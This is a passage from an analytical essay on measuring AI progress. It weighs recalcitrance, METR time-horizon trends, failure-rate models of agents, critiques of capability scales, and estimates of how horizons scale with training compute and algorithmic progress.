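Optimization power also includes researchers, their experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help them. Yudkowsky uses chess to show why looking only at compute is a mistake. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on hardware that ran at 2.4 billion. (Deep Blue also used custom chess chips, which this count may leave out.) These figures omit the programmers' work, and without it, using less compute would seem to make a program stronger. Yudkowsky suggests modelling chess progress as a function of both computing resources and the cumulative time engineers spend on the algorithms.

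For AI, one way to include better methods is to use effective compute as the input. Whitfill and colleagues write the relation as

$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma \log A + \gamma \log C,$$

where A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, C is training compute and α is a constant. They also show that γ is constant only if the relation between effective compute and the horizon is a power law.

Suppose A grows fourfold a year, slightly faster than the 3.5-fold that they estimate. If training compute also grows fourfold, effective compute grows sixteenfold, and the verdicts change:

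| Yearly growth of the horizon | γ, training compute only | Training compute per additional hour | γ, effective compute | Effective compute per additional hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3 | 0.79 | rises 1.33-fold a year | 0.40 | rises 5.3-fold a year |
| H = 4 | 1.00 | constant | 0.50 | rises 4-fold a year |
| H = 10 | 1.66 | falls to 0.4 of its value each year | 0.83 | rises 1.6-fold a year |

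Recalcitrance now rises in all three cases, including the one in which it seemed to be falling steeply. The lower exponents are the better guide for a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run, because a larger run does not itself improve methods. With γ at 0.50, doubling training compute with unchanged methods lengthens the horizon by 41%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an exponent of about 0.45 from real models, which is in the range of these lower exponents.

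However, effective compute is an odd measure of effort. Better methods are partly the result of research, so counting them as an input treats an improvement in AI as if it were part of the cost of the improvement. Bostrom's definition calls for the experiments and the people that produced those methods. Whitfill and colleagues take a step in that direction by assuming that methods improve according to

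$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

The left-hand side is the proportional rate of algorithmic progress, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder further progress becomes as methods improve; both are positive. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The rate of algorithmic progress then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, both measured in doublings a year.

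If λ equals β and both training compute and experimental compute grow fourfold a year, methods also improve fourfold a year, and with γ at 0.50 the horizon grows fourfold too. Whether recalcitrance is rising then depends on how we measure it. The total of training and experimental compute per additional hour of horizon is constant, but effective compute per additional hour rises fourfold a year, and a fixed amount of experimental compute yields a shrinking proportional improvement in methods. We cannot tell from the trend in time horizons alone which of these measures matters for the next year's budget.

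That calculation still leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, using estimates that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year and that labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute in algorithmic research. Halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in their main model. The difference is small mainly because compute grew so much faster than staff. But if AI helped each researcher get much more done, research effort would have grown faster than staff numbers.

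AI assistance makes any acceleration in time horizons harder to interpret. Suppose the horizon's growth speeds up from fourfold to sixfold a year while compute keeps growing fourfold. If we measure effort by compute alone, recalcitrance has started to fall. But if AI assistance has raised the growth of total effort from fourfold to sixfold a year, recalcitrance has not changed.

Yudkowsky made a related argument about Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. He argued that the pace depends on the engineers and on how hard the next chip is to build, and that faster engineers should produce faster doublings. He also raised the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to match the pace the industry expected, even as the difficulty varied, though he did not know how to check this with easily available data. If so, the trend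 was smooth partly because of management decisions. AI developers could likewise keep time horizons growing steadily by spending more whenever progress became harder.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of this style of reasoning. In his debates with Yudkowsky, he preferred well-measured trends to quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as difficulty. That preference is reasonable for someone who expects compute, staff and methods to keep growing as they have, because that person can extrapolate the time horizon without estimating recalcitrance.

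Yudkowsky's reply draws on the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once the US central bank changed its policy. Trends in AI could shift in the same way if investment slows or if AI systems take over much of the research. Forecasting progress under those conditions requires an estimate of what each input contributed, which cannot be derived from an exponential trend in time horizons alone. The trend alone also cannot establish whether recalcitrance is rising, constant or falling. A horizon that quadruples every year is compatible with all three, depending on the scale used to measure capability and on how fast total effort grew.

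## Whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in capability

Counting progress in doublings of the time horizon is only a convention unless each doubling requires the same improvement in the model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests what that improvement might be.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord supposes that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. These are minutes of human working time, so a longer task gives the model more chances to fail. Statisticians call the rate of failure among attempts that have survived so far the hazard rate. If it has a constant value λ, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

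$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Radioactive decay follows the same equation, and the 50% time horizon is the model's half-life:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

A failure rate of 1% a minute gives a horizon of 69 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so the same model would complete a quarter of tasks that take 139 minutes. If developers halve the failure rate, the horizon doubles to 139 minutes, and each further halving doubles it.

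This would explain why a system that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to produce two days' work. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He thinks the model fits METR's data because long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and because agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

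The model also predicts how the 80% and 50% horizons should compare. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and to 0.5 and dividing the two solutions gives

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The failure rate cancels out, so the ratio should be the same for weak and strong models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

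Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits much less well. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The model failed far more often on short tasks than we would expect from its success on long ones.

Some of this gap could be noise. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range the ratio would be 0.25 if the 80% horizon stayed the same. METR also warns that the two horizons are not fully independent, because both come from one curve with two parameters. If a model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can shorten the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

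### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

A low ratio could also mean that failures are concentrated near the start of a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. For humans, k was about 0.37, so people who got through the first few minutes rarely failed later.

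These results persuaded Ord that a constant rate was probably wrong, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He noted that k had barely changed as models improved, and that nearly all the progress had come from a lower failure rate at every point in a task. Under the Weibull curve, each doubling of the horizon still requires the same proportional reduction in the failure rate, as long as k stays the same, but the reduction is smaller than under a constant rate. With k at 0.6, reducing the failure rate by about a third doubles the horizon.

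The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons remained unexplained. Ord had expected a low, human-like k to account for it, but the fit gave the model a k similar to other models'. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, and a ratio of 0.09 would need a k of about 0.48.

The data also hardly favour one curve over another. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's curve on mathematical programming problems, and the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of curve therefore matters little for the 50% horizon, but according to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

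A more basic problem is that the failure rate can appear to fall along these curves even when it is constant on every task. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon across all the tasks is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The overall failure rate appears to drop from 1.2% a minute at the start to 0.4% after 91 minutes because most of the successes on the longer tasks come from the easier half.

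Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a logistic curve like METR's is compatible with failure rates that are constant within each task but differ between tasks, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is well within that range. This ratio is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but it does not show that the model becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

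Zhao suggests using repeated runs to distinguish between the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a 45-minute task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a 90-minute task. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the horizon. The horizon should shrink by more than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and by less than half if it rises.

In METR's published data, Zhao's median estimates for leading models imply that requiring two successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only about 1.3 in the original suite and 1.4 in the larger one. Taken at face value, this means that the failure rate rises. For all five leading models in the original suite, the confidence intervals ruled out a constant or falling rate. But in the newer data the result disappears if Zhao includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The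 test also assumes that repeated runs on the same task are independent of each other. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which Zhao says he checked, so this result too would benefit from replication.

Even if the result holds, it could mean either that mistakes accumulate during a task or that longer tasks are harder per minute of human time. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because METR never gives a model the same task at several lengths. In Zhao's model, k would be around 2 or higher for these systems, so each doubling of the horizon would require cutting the failure rate to a quarter or less.

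Experiments that follow agents through longer tasks do not settle the matter either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths and concluded that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. On average, however, the models completed 76% of short tasks and 50.5% of tasks four times as long, more than the 34% or so that a constant rate predicts. Success did fall faster for some models, such as Qwen3 30B, which completed 22% instead of the predicted 33%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also finds that failure becomes more likely as a run goes on, and advises companies to plan for less than the constant-rate estimate.

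### From falling error rates to longer tasks

As the calculation with steps showed earlier, small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in task length. With a failure rate, we can add compute to that calculation. Suppose that the failure rate is constant within tasks and falls as a power of compute:

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 C^{-a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_0}\, C^{a}$$

If the failure rate falls as a power law with exponent a, the horizon rises as a power law with the same exponent, so the elasticity γ equals a. With a Weibull curve, γ is a/k instead. The next table sets a to 0.5 and uses an invented starting failure rate of 1% a minute.

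| Compute (start = 1) | Failure rate per minute | Success on a one-hour task | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55% | 1.2 hours |
| 100 | 0.1% | 94% | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.4% | 116 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 99.94% | 1,155 hours |

The last hundredfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate tenfold. This raises the success rate on one-hour tasks by about half a percentage point and adds more than a thousand hours to the time horizon.

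The failure rate in this calculation must fall much faster with compute than the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, unless better methods account for nearly all of the progress. The exponent for loss is only about 0.05. If the failure rate fell that slowly, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon by 12%, and the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes would have taken more than 10⁷⁰ times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of about 0.45 would mean that a tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the failure rate by roughly 65%.

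*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested how model size affects the number of steps a model can carry out. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied the knowledge and the plan that the task required, so any mistakes were failures of execution.

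The study used the Qwen3 and Gemma3 model families, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was still free of errors in less than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size, although the researchers did not try to estimate an exponent from at most four sizes per family.

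Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it may arise because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the same way it began. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but their accuracy still fell when it contained them.

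Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This complicates estimates of the returns to compute, because part of the increase in horizons around the arrival of reasoning models may come from removing a weakness that scaling up models alone would not have fixed. Leading reasoning models also differed widely. When they had to process all the words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

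Adding numbers from a list is very different from software engineering, and an ordinary program could do it. The scoring also gave models no credit for correcting their mistakes. The experiments therefore show that assuming a constant error rate is too simple, but they cannot establish how quickly failures accumulate in tasks where models can correct their mistakes.

Long tasks may also be hard because they are more likely to contain one very difficult part. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* builds a model on this idea. Imagine that a task draws some number of random values, n_T, and the AI draws n_M from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if it has the highest value of all, which happens with probability

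$$\frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}.$$

If n_T is proportional to the human time for the task, the formula is METR's logistic curve with a steepness, β, of 1. METR's fits for 14 models gave values of β between 0.71 and 1.13, so the prediction of 1 is reasonably good. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. This ratio fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than Ord's ratio of 0.32 does, but it does not fit Claude Opus 4.5, whose ratio is 0.09.

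Each doubling of the horizon doubles the AI's odds of success on any given task. The post compares this to Hex, a board game in which a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. If compute played the same role in METR's tasks, the horizon would be proportional to compute, and γ would be 1. Ord replied that a series of challenges of varying difficulty would be more realistic than a contest with only the hardest one. The post acknowledges that neither model is perfect, since AIs can recover from small errors and can also fail at easy subtasks.

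### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

Both models assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI as human time increases. Fithian and Drew Nguyen checked this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve uses a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Fithian and Nguyen replaced that line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which could rise at different speeds but never fall.

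Their other statistical model uses item-response theory, the method behind many standardised exams. It estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The time a task takes humans helps to predict its difficulty, but a task can be easier or harder than others of the same length. The model also allows for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome. In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

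To test the predictions on held-out data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four of them and predicted the results for the fifth. They compared their models with a version of METR's method in which every AI's curve is equally steep. METR had tried this version itself, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. The new models had better average scores on all twelve measures. For most individual AIs, though, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the three methods gave nearly the same curves.

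Task difficulty hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside this range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability is enough to double it several times.

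The coefficients listed in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* can be converted into horizons on METR's original suite, which gives an idea of which models crossed the range:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
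| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |

GPT-3.5 was still below the range, at about 36 seconds, so the leading models entered it with GPT-4. They left it in late 2024. Time horizons seemed to grow faster that year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR first estimated this faster trend from only six data points, but the larger suite of January 2026 showed it again.

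The flat range, where the scale is easy for models to cross, seems unable to explain most of the speed-up. This is an inference from the results of Nguyen and Fithian, who do not say that the speed-up was an illusion. When they rescale their estimates of ability, the values almost coincide with METR's published horizons on its logarithmic chart. METR's straight line passes through the flat range without bending, so its published horizons behave more like ability scores than like durations. A speed-up on that chart is therefore also a speed-up in estimated ability.

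Growth also stayed fast after the leading models left the flat range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, METR's estimates rose from about one hour to nearly five, doubling roughly every four months. The flat range probably matters more to anyone who reads the horizons of GPT-4 and its contemporaries literally. For some of those models, the corrected horizon lies outside METR's 95% confidence interval. An elasticity calculated from corrected horizons inside the range would also be too high for longer tasks.

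Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relation between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to 30 hours. Longer tasks might be unusually easy or hard for their length, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

### Scales without equal intervals

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critics of METR's chart, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One more degree on a thermometer means the same amount of warming whether the day is cold or hot. Nobody has shown that one more unit on any AI scale always means the same gain in capability, so claims that progress is exponential or slowing down may reflect only the choice of scale.

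A student who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who answers four, but few people would say 50% better. Loss can be measured exactly, but so can a person's reaction time, and someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Elo ratings precisely measure the odds of winning, which are most of what we mean by ability at chess but much less of what we mean by ability at programming.

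The objection also applies to item-response models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each AI model, combines results from many benchmarks in a similar way to the model above. It has to assume a particular curve relating an AI model's ability to its test scores, and this assumption determines the distances between AI models. A different curve could keep them in the same order and fit the results about as well, but change those distances.

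Lewis thinks it would be absurd to treat the hours in a time horizon as amounts of capability, even though time horizons have a true zero and four hours is twice two hours. METR's estimate rose from under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that single update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5.

He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as a problem gets harder for them, so a steady improvement in an AI's ability would appear as exponential growth in human time. Each doubling might then be closer to an equal gain in capability than each added hour is, although he doubts that we can confirm that equal steps on any scale are equal gains.

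Lewis also has a different explanation for the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both time horizons and ECI. Around then, models moved on to harder tests that may separate strong from weak models more sharply. If so, steady progress would look faster on those tests, and the agreement between the two measures would not independently confirm the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates cannot rule this out, because they assume that all tasks separate models equally sharply. Lewis's explanation weakens the argument that the speed-up was real, but there is little direct evidence that it was an illusion.

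The best reply is that human time is worth measuring even if ability does not rise linearly with it. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An hour of labour has a price, so a developer considering a larger training run can ask how many more hours of human work a model could do in one task, without first deciding how much more intelligent it would be.

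This reply seems sufficient for defining recalcitrance, which requires a checkable unit but not a theory of intelligence. It does not establish how the horizon relates to economic value. Kwa notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. OpenAI also found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software tasks, and Kwa writes that he does not know why.

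The unit also applies only to the type of work measured. When METR used the same method on computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The claim that compute per additional hour is rising or falling therefore makes sense for software tasks but has no clear meaning for AI in general.

### Infinite horizons

A system that could do everything people can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon, even though its ability would be finite, because it would succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon, because a finite number of doublings always gives a finite one. If AI does reach that level, the growth of time horizons must become superexponential at some point.

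An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes one potentially fatal mistake per hour of human work and notices and repairs a share q of its mistakes. Only the unrepaired ones count as failures, so its horizon is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{1-q} \text{ hours}.$$

When a model repairs 50% of its mistakes, its horizon is 1.4 hours. If this repair rate rises by ten percentage points every year, the horizon grows to 1.7, 2.3, 3.5 and then 6.9 hours. In the fifth year the model repairs every mistake, and the horizon is infinite. Equal yearly gains in the repair rate thus make the horizon grow faster each year.

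If the share of mistakes the model fails to repair instead halves every year, the horizon doubles every year indefinitely. The repair rate can approach 100% in both versions, but it reaches 100% only in the first. The argument for superexponential growth therefore depends on AI reaching full human ability, and it gives no date for when growth should become faster than exponential.

Human results also complicate the argument. Ord notes that in METR's original data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. By METR's measure, these people have a finite horizon, so an AI that only matched them would have one too. An infinite horizon requires something closer to matching the person best suited to each task, with enough persistence to finish it.

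In item-response theory, the horizon can become infinite at finite ability only if difficulty eventually stops rising with human time. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is a small example of what that might look like. A two-year project may be hardly more difficult than a one-year project for a system that can plan and correct its own work. Zhao's results, however, could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time for the tasks measured so far.

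Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but he is more cautious about forecasts that depend on it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, uses a model in which one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten more doublings are needed and the next one will take four months. If all of them take four months, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and the horizon would be infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, the total is 64 months. Yet the first three doublings would take 12, 11 and 13 months respectively, a difference too small to detect given METR's wide confidence intervals.

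## Training compute and time horizon in tests and forecasts

To measure γ, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute, cleanly, researchers would need a series of models that differ only in compute. Training them at the scale of today's leading models would be extremely expensive. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used the nearest substitute, two families of models that developers had already released in several sizes.

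### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

The families were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained all the models in its family with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in training compute. Smaller differences include data quality and some distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. Otherwise they estimated the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks, using a method METR had developed. The method finds the horizon that would produce a model's score, given how long the benchmark's questions take people. It fails when a score is close to chance, so they left the smallest Qwen model out of the results for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which even the second-smallest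 did little better than guessing.

They fitted one equation to all 30 data points:

$$\log Y = a_j + \gamma \log C$$

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. The constant a_j has a separate value for each combination of model family and benchmark, which allows for better methods in one family or harder questions in one benchmark. The slope γ is the same for every combination. If γ is really constant, the points for each combination should lie on a straight line, parallel to the others.

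The single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that the constants left unexplained (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). But the lines levelled off for the largest models, which had shorter horizons than the slope predicted.

This need not mean that returns to compute diminish faster at large scale. Meta trained all three Llama sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text. The smallest model was therefore trained on far more text per parameter than is optimal according to the Chinchilla results, and much of its compute did little to improve it. Developers of leading models have probably kept the ratio of text to parameters closer to constant. To correct for the difference, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved it. With this adjustment, R² rose to 0.949 and γ was about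 0.454.

At that slope, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Because γ is well below 1, each additional unit of compute adds fewer hours to the horizon than the last, as long as methods stay the same.

An R² of 0.949 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it might seem, because compute varied by about four orders of magnitude and almost any curve that rises steadily over such a range will lie fairly close to a line. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope change with compute, the fitted slope fell as compute grew, and R² rose to 0.972, which removed almost half of the remaining error. The 30 points also come from only two model families, with the same models appearing on several benchmarks, so they are not independent. Whitfill and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with a constant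 γ but not decisive.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) cite the result as evidence of a power law, but note that some of the horizons are imputed. They attribute the power law to errors at each step of a task, as in the earlier derivation from accuracy per step. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as the loss does under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving it would take about 90 times the compute, and γ would be about 0.15, a third of the measured value.

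### Comparisons across developers and years

A simpler approach is to plot time horizons against training compute for every model with data on both. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* did this with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The fitted line has a slope of 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with about five times the task length. A separate fit to four GPT models had a lower slope and matched its data points more closely.

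| Models compared | Slope | Horizon after ten times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with nearly fixed methods | 0.454 | 2.8 times as long | 4.6-fold |
| Four GPT models | 0.509 | 3.2 times as long | 3.9-fold |
| Models from many developers | 0.694 | 4.9 times as long | 2.7-fold |

The differences become very large in long extrapolations. Over five more orders of magnitude of compute, the slopes in the table would make the horizon about 190, 350 or 3,000 times as long. The post uses the steepest slope to estimate that a 10³¹ FLOP training run would produce a horizon of about two and a half months. It treats that run as an upper bound because the run would take 500,000 Nvidia GB300 chips a year.

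Only the first row comes close to holding methods fixed. Between one GPT model and the next, OpenAI increased its compute and also improved its methods, and a fit to compute alone credits compute with both. Suppose training compute grows by g_C doublings a year and better methods multiply effective compute by a further g_A doublings a year. If every model followed these trends exactly, the measured slope would be

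$$\gamma\left(1 + \frac{g_A}{g_C}\right).$$

With methods improving 3.5-fold a year (1.81 doublings) and training compute growing 4.5-fold (2.17 doublings), a true γ of 0.454 would look like 0.83.

Real models do not follow the trends so neatly, and some flatten the slope. The post mentions Qwen2 72B, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Recent models with modest compute and good methods flatten the line because they sit high on the left of the chart. The slope of 0.694 therefore depends on which models are in the sample, and the post acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of compute and methods.

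Compute explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length across developers, and release date explained more, which surprised the post's author. A commenter pointed out that METR mostly tests models that were at the frontier when they came out. Among those models, a later release date usually means both more compute and better methods. If developers trained compute-optimal models of many sizes, compute would probably predict the time horizon much better.

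The compute figures also have problems. Epoch AI had no estimates for several important models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another commenter observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both were trained extensively with reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may affect the horizon quite differently from a FLOP spent on predicting text, so a single total for training compute leaves out part of what changed between models.

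### From compute growth to horizon growth

The growth model of Whitfill and colleagues starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, and F can be any smooth function. Effective compute grows by g_C + g_A doublings a year, and each of those gives γ doublings of the horizon. The growth of the horizon, also in doublings a year, is therefore

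$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A).$$

With experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, methods settle into improving at λ/β times its growth rate, as shown earlier (λ is the benefit of more experiments, and β is how much harder new improvements become to find). Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months. Replacing g_A gives

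$$g_Y = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right),$$

where g_E is the growth of experimental compute. Finally, they assume that developers divide their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate g as the total:

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

If γ, λ and β are constant, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that of R&D compute. An appendix to the study uses an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With γ at 0.454, the multiplier is about 0.89, so if compute doubled twice a year, the horizon would double about 1.8 times a year. This roughly matches the nearly equal growth rates of OpenAI's compute and time horizons, although the 0.95 estimate comes from a calculation that also includes the contribution of research staff.

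The forecast doesn't use the value of γ directly, but it requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from historical trends. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio of the two rates, λ/β, was also roughly steady, which implies that γ was too.

The two trends could look the same even if this inference were wrong. If γ had been falling as models grew, and developers had compensated by letting models reason for longer before answering, the horizon would still have grown steadily alongside compute. γ also cannot stay constant forever if horizons eventually grow superexponentially while compute does not. The test on Llama and Qwen matters because it is the only part of the study that keeps methods nearly fixed, but it covers models much weaker than those in the forecast.

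### How much of the growth came from better methods

The same equation gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. If we know how fast the horizon and training compute grew, we can solve for the rest:

$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

This is how Whitfill and colleagues get their estimate of a 3.5-fold yearly gain from better methods. The figure is close to an earlier estimate based on language-model loss, and has the advantage of including improvements made after the initial training on text, which loss measurements don't include. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

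The interval is so wide partly because the result is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, and that effect is sensitive to γ. In the next table, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, which is METR's original rate, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Assumed γ | Yearly gain from better methods | Share of horizon growth from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.3-fold | 57% |
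| 0.454 | 3.3-fold | 44% |
| 0.51 | 2.4-fold | 37% |
| 0.69 | 1.3-fold | 15% |

The last row uses the slope from the comparison across developers. That slope already includes some of the benefit of better methods, so using it here leaves almost nothing to attribute to them separately.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the 3.5-fold estimate to attribute 46% of horizon growth to algorithmic progress, with a range of 31% to 71%. A calculation using a capability index built from many benchmarks gave 52%, and one using the earlier estimate from language-model loss gave 40%. About half therefore seems a reasonable central estimate, though none of these calculations is precise.

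In the growth model, if compute stopped growing, horizon growth would keep slowing rather than continue exponentially at half speed. Better methods come from experiments, and the number of experiments has grown with compute. With experimental compute fixed, methods would still improve, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

Better methods may also depend on compute more directly. Tadepalli describes a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. Of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency that they could account for between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale. Only a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period was independent of scale. If this is right, developers cannot increase A and C independently, and someone training small models would have missed much of the gain attributed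 to better methods in the last table.

### The forecast under slower compute growth

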